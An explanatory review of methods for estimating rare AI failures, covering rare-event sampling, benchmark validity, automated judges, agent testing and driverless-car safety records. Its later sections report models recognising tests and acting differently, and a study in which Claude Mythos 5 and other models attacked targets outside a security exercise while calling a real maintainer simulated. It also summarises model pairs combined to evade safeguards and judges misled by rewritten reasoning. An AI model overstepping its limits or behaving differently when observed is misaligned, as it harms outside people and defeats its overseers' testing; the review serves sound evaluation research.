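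The tester needs a way to measure how close a case is to failure. Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and compared its internal activations on new cases with those on cases already labelled as failures. They estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules, and their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent, so the trial can't show that the estimates are accurate to 2.6 percent. The tester also has to assume what share of users are attackers. If attackers cause nearly all the failures, doubling the assumed share roughly doubles the estimated failure rate.

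*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to half-written answers. Suppose a program starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few words. The model's activations suggest that 98 will probably end harmlessly and two look risky. The program continues with 50 answers from each group. The harmless ones now weigh 0.0196 each and the risky ones 0.0004, so each group keeps its total weight. After several rounds, the program estimates the failure rate by adding up the weights of the answers that end in failure. The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, and the method doesn't require building a second model.

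The savings in samples were modest. On TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, the researchers estimated the chance of a toxic story at about 1.24 in 100,000. Their best way of grouping needed half as many samples as plain sampling, while random grouping needed more than five times as many. The average of 40 runs was within about 4 percent of the reference value, which was based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, but estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself.

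The method also allows old samples to be reused when the definition of failure widens. The retailer may need this if it decides after a complaint that more kinds of answers are dangerous. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story and reused their old samples, the best versions of their method gave estimates within about 2 percent of the new reference value. Reusing samples from Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because that second model had learned to produce only the original kind of failure.

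### Scoring the estimates

Researchers compare methods by checking their estimates against known probabilities, and the choice of score can change which method ranks best. With squared relative error, a common score, an estimate ten times too high scores 81 and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801. An estimate that is too low never scores worse than 1, even if it is zero. A method that always estimates zero risk would therefore rank above one that is usually right but sometimes ten times too high. Yang and colleagues instead measure error in orders of magnitude, which penalizes estimates ten times too high and ten times too low equally and gives an estimate of zero an infinite error.

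Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, offer a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫<sub>q</sub><sup>p</sup> (t − q)(t + ε)<sup>−α</sup> dt

The variable t runs from the true value to the estimate, ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite, and α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimating and overestimating. A further weight makes losses comparable between rare and very rare events. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times the high one's. The true probability still gets the best score at either setting, so the heavier penalty for underestimating doesn't reward exaggerated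 estimates.

One study compared several methods on models with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. On the balanced score, the study's own splitting method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better.

The heavier penalty for underestimates makes sense for the retailer. If the assistant gives ten dangerous answers a month but the estimate is one, the retailer may launch it without a human check, and the dangerous answers could harm customers. If the estimate is a hundred, the retailer pays for checks it didn't need. A developer choosing which of a thousand possible failures to investigate might reasonably prefer the balanced score, because false alarms would use up its staff's time.

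### Undefined failures and unknown requests

All these methods need somebody to define the failure well enough for a judge to recognise it. If judge 4 passes every answer in Polish, the estimate will be zero even for a second model that gives dangerous answers in Polish half the time. The methods also miss failures that nobody has thought of. For example, if the judge checks only product advice, they won't detect the assistant revealing one customer's address to another.

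Estimating how often a system will fail in use also requires knowing what people will ask. Importance sampling, as Angell and Yang use it, gives the failure probability for one fixed input. To estimate failures over a month of requests, the retailer needs a sample of requests in their true proportions, which is hard to get because attackers change their wording when an attempt fails. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test requests and those received in use, and changes in the requests after launch would add to those differences.

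The evidence is also weakest for the failures that matter most. Researchers have confirmed estimates near one in a billion only for single words in small models. For harmful answers from larger models, the reference values rarely go below one in 10,000. Most of the methods also need the model's weights or internal activations, so a retailer that rents its model would have to ask the developer to run them.

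A retailer without that access can still use repeated sampling and the straight line, and test the line on its own data. It could fit the line to 300 of its 3,000 prompts, forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 2,700, and repeat this with different random groups of 300. If the forecasts are regularly too low, it shouldn't trust the line at ten million. If they are accurate, it has checked the line over a ninefold increase in the number of prompts, but still has to assume that the line holds over the remaining increase of several thousandfold.

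## Whether test results hold outside the test

The rule of three extends a clean result from 3,000 prompts to other prompts drawn in the same way. To extend it to the retailer's customers, the developer needs a match between test and use on four points:

- The system in use is the one that the developer tested.
- It runs under similar conditions, with the same tools and the same kind of conversation.
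- The test inputs represent the requests that customers will send.
- The measure captures the property in the claim.

Richard and colleagues call for these four matches in their review of military testing. A close match on three points doesn't make up for a failure on the fourth. For example, a test with three million realistic prompts provides no evidence about dangerous advice if the judge looks only for swear words.

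### What a score measures

Nobody can observe safety or reasoning ability directly, so testers pick something they can count and treat it as a sign of the property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where examiners cannot observe personality directly either.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The task can fail to test the phenomenon, because a model might solve the problems by recalling similar ones. The metric can also fail to measure success at the task, because a model might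 lose marks for writing "twelve" where the key has "12".

The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists coded the papers. About 78 percent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

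These figures describe what researchers wrote down, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. The coding also involved considerable judgment. On 46 papers coded by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out the private tests that developers run before a release. Still, a retailer that reads "94 percent on a safety benchmark" shouldn't assume that anyone has checked what the score measures.

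The assistant's own test has this problem. Its 3,000 prompts try to provoke harmful answers, so a clean result mostly shows that the assistant refuses under pressure. The leaflet's false claim that a bleach-based cleaner is safe to mix with descaler would cause harm if the assistant repeated it in response to an innocent question. A test of refusals could miss that error, even though repeating the claim and giving in to a harmful prompt both count as "dangerous product advice".

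A test can also measure skills it wasn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues note that 21 percent of the benchmarks require a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. In a safety test, formatting errors can make a model look safer than it is if the judge can't read a badly formatted answer and records it as "no dangerous advice found".

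### Leaked questions

Language models are trained on a large part of the public web, which can include test questions. A model may then answer those questions from memory. Bean and colleagues found that 43 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones, and they warn that reuse makes test questions more likely to end up in training data.

The size of the error depends on the share of questions that leaked and on how much the leak helped:

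score = c × a + (1 − c) × b

If a fifth of a test's questions leaked, and a model gets 98 percent of those right but only 60 percent of the others, it scores 67.6 percent. The leak has added 7.6 points, which could easily be more than the gap between two competing models.

Leaks do more harm to a claim about rare failures. If all 3,000 safety prompts had leaked together with approved replies, the assistant could pass every one and still fail on one new prompt in 50. The developer can check for this by writing new prompts of the same kind and difficulty and keeping them private. An assistant that fails one time in 50 would almost certainly fail at least once on just 300 of them.

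New wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also learn what safety tests look like in general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that learning this in training may make models behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. The assistant might pass the 300 new prompts because they would also look like a safety test.

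### Errors by automated judges

Most of the benchmarks in the 2025 review scored at least some answers by exact matching, which works for arithmetic but not for advice about cleaning products. About 17 percent used a language model to judge at least some answers. As calculated earlier, a judge that misses 40 percent of failures weakens the bound from a clean test. Evidence on how often language models make mistakes as judges is mixed.

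The results look best for software tasks. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhuge and colleagues in which judges that gathered their own evidence came close to the reliability of human markers. Results were worse on the first benchmark of expert verdicts on the step-by-step records of AI agents, which Lù and colleagues built in 2025. No judge did well across all types of task. Weng and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning also changed the verdicts.

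Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect. They rewrote the reasoning that agents had recorded but left the actions unchanged, which raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. That is the maximum across their experiments, and a typical judge may do much better. Still, the result suggests that a judge checking whether the retailer's assistant issued improper refunds should look at the refunds and ignore the assistant's account of why it issued them.

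Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges suit exploration and sorting better than certification. However, a developer with three million answers to mark has little choice but to use a model judge, so the practical remedy is to test the judge as well. The developer can plant answers that experts know to be dangerous and count how many the judge catches. A judge that catches 100 out of 100 could still miss about 3 percent of dangerous answers, by the same calculation as for the assistant. The planted answers should also cover every language that customers use.

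### Inputs that represent actual use

Testers often use questions that are already available. In about 12 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, every item came from a readily available dataset. Only 17 percent drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

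A large test may include few prompts of some kinds. Suppose 60 of the assistant's 3,000 prompts were long conversations and the assistant passed them all. The upper bound on the failure rate for long conversations alone is about 1 in 20. If they make up a tenth of the retailer's ten million monthly requests, there could be as many as about 50,000 failures a month among them, five times the maximum that the overall bound seemed to allow. The retailer should list the main kinds of request, estimate the share of each, and ask for a separate bound for every kind that matters.

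Even a test that perfectly represents the requests an assistant gets now can't establish how it will handle future ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that developers keep back for testing) but behave differently elsewhere.

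In one experiment, researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models scored about the same on pictures from the camera types in the training data, but some did markedly better than others on pictures from a camera type missing from that data. The researchers found similar effects in language processing, genetics and the prediction of patients' risks from medical records.

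An AI assistant can pass a test and still fail outside it because many rules can fit the same examples. One version of the assistant might learn to warn customers whenever two products react dangerously, and another to warn them whenever the word "mix" appears. Both pass a test in which every customer uses the word "mix" and asks about products that react dangerously. If a customer later writes "can I pour in the descaler straight after the bleach?", only the first version gives a warning.

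To tell the two versions apart, the developer needs to test them under changed conditions, such as new wordings, new products or a different language, because a larger test of the same kind would not distinguish them. Even a version retrained with the same data and settings may match the old score and still fail in new places, so the developer has to repeat these tests after retraining.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

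Tests usually look different from ordinary use, with tidier prompts, oddly high stakes and sometimes invented company names. If a model notices these differences and behaves better because of them, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Recognizing a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it are easy to confuse, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behavior.

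There is fairly strong evidence that models can recognize tests. In 2025, researchers showed leading models records of conversations and asked which came from tests. The models did well above chance, according to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether the internal activations of six models also distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read those activations, to tell the two apart. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for every model picked out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a probe may respond to differences in style that the model itself never uses.

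A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading internal activations indicated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing that it did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in one evaluation of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules). The comparison is useful for spotting contrived tests, but Beam's developers warn that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one.

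To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to alter that recognition and keep the rest of the task the same. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, adding or removing passages about being tested, and the rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted the internal signal for test awareness in several models, and safety-related behaviour shifted by an amount and in a direction that varied between models.

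A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Because the direction of the effect varies, evaluators can't correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount.

### The UK institute's replay study

The second possibility became urgent in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, but the model had described them as a simulated "persona". If that description explained the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

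Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed wording that misleadingly called people simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

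From there, the researchers either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. When it carried on, another program made up the replies from the model's tools, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. By the arithmetic used earlier, 25 attacks in 25 runs imply a true rate of at least 89 percent under those conditions, with 95 percent confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

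The rates apply to a model already partway through an attack, and "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying it out. The rates would probably be lower for a model starting afresh. The researchers also point out that an operator would normally put a prohibition in the instructions rather than in a summary. But these details don't explain why the model's answers changed with the evidence while its actions stayed the same.

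The researchers ran the same test on six other models. All six consistently answered that an attack would cause real harm, but five of them frequently attacked anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. D'Amour and colleagues described a similar pattern, in which models that looked alike on one measure differed on another, although these models differ in far more than their random numbers. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5 and two versions of Claude Opus.

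The retailer therefore needs tests in which the assistant acts, not just answers questions, to support a claim about what it does. An assistant can correctly explain that it must not refund a purchase to a stranger's account and then issue such a refund in the middle of a long task.

The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. None of the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

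Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, because they lack information about the training. Whatever the cause, they advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that it is in a simulation. OpenAI also found such statements in real use, in 0.76 percent of internal traffic from its coding tool. If the same rate applied to the retailer's assistant, ten million requests would produce 76,000 of them. Testers can also give a model a wrong description of its environment. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

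### Lower attack rates and greater suspicion

One replayed incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so the researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises. Each had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They ran each exercise two to five times per model.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for not attacking |
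|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models with zero attacks in the table held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly did so because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack in an easier setting or with better skills. Opus 5.5 mostly did so because an attack would be harmful or against the rules, which is more reassuring. Its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises, so the upper bound on its attack rate is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 34, depending on how alike the repeats were.

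The researchers say they can't be confident that the fall from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models reflects an improvement in how the models follow limits. Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of runs, while the later models' output did so much more often. The later models may behave better, or they may be better at detecting when they are being tested, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

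Mythos 5 could also recognize the test more often than its unprompted output suggested. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Its high attack rate is still easier to interpret than the other models' low rates, since it rarely showed any sign of performing for an examiner. GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. In 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the replies from its tools were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

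Some of the measurements are rough. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher with more room. Opus 5 generated the simulated surroundings and classified the results for all eight models, including itself. The study also covers only security exercises, so its percentages can't be applied to a shop assistant. These weaknesses alone are very unlikely to explain a difference as large as 60 percent versus 1 percent.

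### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Järviniemi and colleagues tested models that acted over many steps, used tools and relied on summaries of their own earlier work. Each of these features complicates the use of test methods designed for more predictable systems. Richard and colleagues drew 240 testing practices from 26 mostly official documents and identified eight assumptions about the tested system that the practices rely on.

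| What established methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can describe the possible behaviour and divide it into classes | The agent makes up its course of action as it goes |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up, and a page it finds may contain instructions |
| The set of connected tools and services stays fixed | Tools and further agents can join after the test |
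| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays current until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new release |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities during the task |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no tester has seen |
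| A person can supervise the system | The agent works faster and is harder to follow |

The first assumption lets testers try one case from each class and skip the rest. Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning agent that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area, and the other moves the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A method that sorts cases by type would class both as "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

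The weakening of the sixth assumption is hard to detect from outside, because an agent's output can look the same whether it changed its priorities in response to new information that justifies the change or because it misunderstood what its commander wants. In the retailer's case, a sudden rise in approved refunds might mean that the assistant has correctly noticed a faulty batch of kettles, or that it has started to treat customer satisfaction as its goal.

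Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that two models that each complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests produced unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time when an attacker used them in combination. Because the attack was deliberate, this figure doesn't give a rate for ordinary teams of agents, but it shows that testing models separately can't establish that they are safe together. Testing the whole team can also be inconclusive. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported benefit was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

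Richard and colleagues mostly inferred these problems from descriptions of the methods and of agents, and did not test how badly the methods fail. They relied on public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and on about a dozen interviews with people they knew. Classified programmes may already have solutions. The table is best read as a list of places to look for problems, whose severity will differ from one agent to another.

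### Narrower claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues don't think the documented methods can support a broad claim such as "the agent behaves safely". They think four narrower kinds of claim can be justified, provided the methods behind them mature.

The first limits the agent to a stated role and setting. Makers of self-driving cars do this by declaring the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle, then sampling test scenarios from that range. The retailer could similarly restrict its claim to refund requests in English and Polish for products bought within the past year, and pass everything else to a clerk. This works less well where an opponent tries to create situations outside the declared range.

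Other claims cover every step the agent takes. A tester who checks only the final answer would pass an assistant that refunded the right amount after opening three other customers' accounts. To check the steps, the tester has to record each one and compare it with rules about order, permissions and side effects. This is slower than checking only the answer, and somebody has to write the rules.

A claim can also rest on rules that a separate program enforces while the agent runs, like the block on large refunds described earlier. The claim then depends much less on the model behaving well. But this works only for limits that somebody can state precisely, such as a maximum refund, and not for instructions like "treat customers fairly".

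The remaining claim concerns variation between runs. The developer repeats a task many times with the same version, tools and starting memory, and records how much the results differ. This gives the retailer a baseline. If the assistant normally approves 61 to 66 of 100 standard refund requests, the retailer has reason to investigate a result of 80 but not one of 64.

Investigators may need to examine the agent's memory. Testers can change one stored item at a time, keeping everything else the same, to see whether the behaviour changes. Correcting the fault is harder, because the agent may already have copied a false note into summaries or passed it to other agents. Many methods for tracing and repairing such errors are still research proposals. The review offers no tested remedy for the problem of human supervision and leaves it to specialists in human performance.

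Some of this evidence can come only from a system in service, and it goes out of date. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that uncertainty which testing can't remove should have an owner and defined expiry conditions. This goes further than Koch's list of changes that invalidate a result, described earlier, because an agent's behaviour can drift without any change that someone would think to list. A shift in measured behaviour or the addition of an agent to a team could reopen the approval. Richard and colleagues also point to American medical device rules that let a maker get a limited range of future changes approved in advance.

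The entry attached to the assistant's 3,000-prompt result might read: "Expires after 90 days, or when anyone connects a new tool, or when approvals on the 100 standard requests leave the range 61 to 66. Owner: head of customer service." When the result expires, the owner has to decide whether to retest the assistant, restrict it or withdraw it. The figures here are arbitrary, and Richard and colleagues name choosing the thresholds as a main unsolved problem. The retailer will retest constantly because of chance variation if the range is too narrow, and will keep relying on a result that no longer holds if it is too wide.

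Some monitoring systems keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, which reduces false alarms but can hide a slow decline. If improper refunds rose by 2 percent a week and the monitor compared each week only with the one before, no single change would look alarming, yet the rate would almost triple in a year. To catch this, the retailer can keep a frozen copy of the assistant as it was when tested, including its memory, and regularly compare how it and the current assistant handle the same sample of real requests.

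## Evidence from systems in use

Once the retailer launches the assistant, real customers supply the inputs that testers had to imitate. They send ten million requests a month, in the true proportions and including kinds that nobody thought to test. If the retailer could see every failure among these requests, it would soon know far more about rare failures than it could learn from any test before launch.

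Use also tends to expose the faults that matter most. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary driving with tests of self-driving cars in difficult scenarios. Ordinary driving soon reveals the common faults, while the difficult scenarios may mostly reveal very rare ones, which add little to the risk. Neither method was better in every case the paper modelled, so a developer has good reason to use both.

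But when a system fails in use, people bear the consequences. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that damaged public confidence and shut down the programmes behind them. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Many other failures go unseen. A customer who mixes two cleaning products on an AI assistant's advice may blame the products, and one who is wrongly denied a refund may shop elsewhere. The system also keeps changing, so a year of experience may cover several versions.

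Self-driving cars have an unusually detailed public record. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies in the United States to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rate to beat is p = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per mile. If each mile counts as an independent test, the earlier rule for clean test results applies, again with 95 percent confidence:

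(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

At the fatality rate of human drivers, there would be three deaths on average over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before launch by test driving alone.

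### What the driverless record can show

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their figure requires miles without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. Waymo's car did nothing to cause this, but the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and includes deaths in broader categories:

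| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |

The last row works out to about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large, even with so few crashes.

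The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways from these rates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate for the 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. It can't adjust for time of day because it has no hourly data on human mileage. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they reflect how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could.

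Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises earlier comparisons, reports that injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re did the original research with Waymo, so it isn't independent.

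Teoh and colleagues published their study through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read the written accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This screening matters because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes judged reportable in about 50 million driverless miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

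Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably reflects location, because Waymo's baseline is weighted towards the streets its cars use and the other covers the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is almost 50% below even the lower baseline, although that comparison is unfair to Waymo. The evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline.

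The independent study found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence. On comparable roads, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

None of these rates apply to Waymo's competitors, most of which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. Counts without mileage can also mislead. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the number of self-driving incidents rose slightly while the number per mile fell slightly, although both trends could be due to chance.

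### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend such detailed probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them when there are few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

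Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car meets its engineering target of a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per mile, which would make it 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor wants 95 percent confidence in the weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

The stated belief leaves open how the 90 percent is spread over rates below the target, and how the 10 percent is spread over rates above it. The method therefore uses the distribution that gives the claim the least support after a clean record. It puts the whole 90 percent exactly at the target, because an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate p, because a car there has the best chance of avoiding a death among all the rates that make the claim false.

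The assessor then updates this distribution on n miles without a death:

confidence = 0.9(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [0.9(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + 0.1(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

The probability that the car is excellent reaches 95 percent after about 69 million miles with a clean record, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An excellent car has a 99 percent chance of a clean record over 69 million miles, and a poor one has a 47 percent chance. Multiplying these chances by the starting beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.893 and 0.047, and 0.893 is 95 percent of their sum.

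The driving raised the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so most of the support comes from the starting belief. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 273 million miles, and one who starts at 10 percent needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high starting belief could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify, or from the record of similar systems. Either could help, but starting with 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is still a strong assumption. The method also can't support any claim stronger than the original target, however far the car drives.

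By the same reasoning, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable distribution now makes the good car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is the poor one. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. It uses the paper's limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> per mile, and a limit of 10<sup>−12</sup> would reduce it to about 0.9 billion. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign after a death could also make the earlier data obsolete.

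### Logs that omit the type of failure

A company may know that its system failed without having recorded how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines how much this omission matters. Its example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

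When there were no failures, the missing detail did not change how many decisions the monitor had to get right, but after one failure it made a large difference. In one case, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knew the type of failure then needed about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred. An assessor who started with a weaker belief and knew the type could not regain confidence, however many correct decisions followed.

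The type of failure matters because a monitor can meet a target for total failures while almost never missing a danger. If the log records a missed danger, a sceptic can argue that a good monitor's few failures would nearly all be false alarms, so this monitor is probably bad. An assessor who ignores the type of failure may be dangerously optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious. If the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

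These are worst-case calculations on invented data, so the ratio of a thousand doesn't describe any actual car. They also assume that someone has classified every decision correctly. That is difficult after an intervention, because a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Still, adding a field to a log takes little work, so the retailer should record whether the assistant wrongly granted or wrongly refused a refund, not just "refund error".

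### The sepsis model

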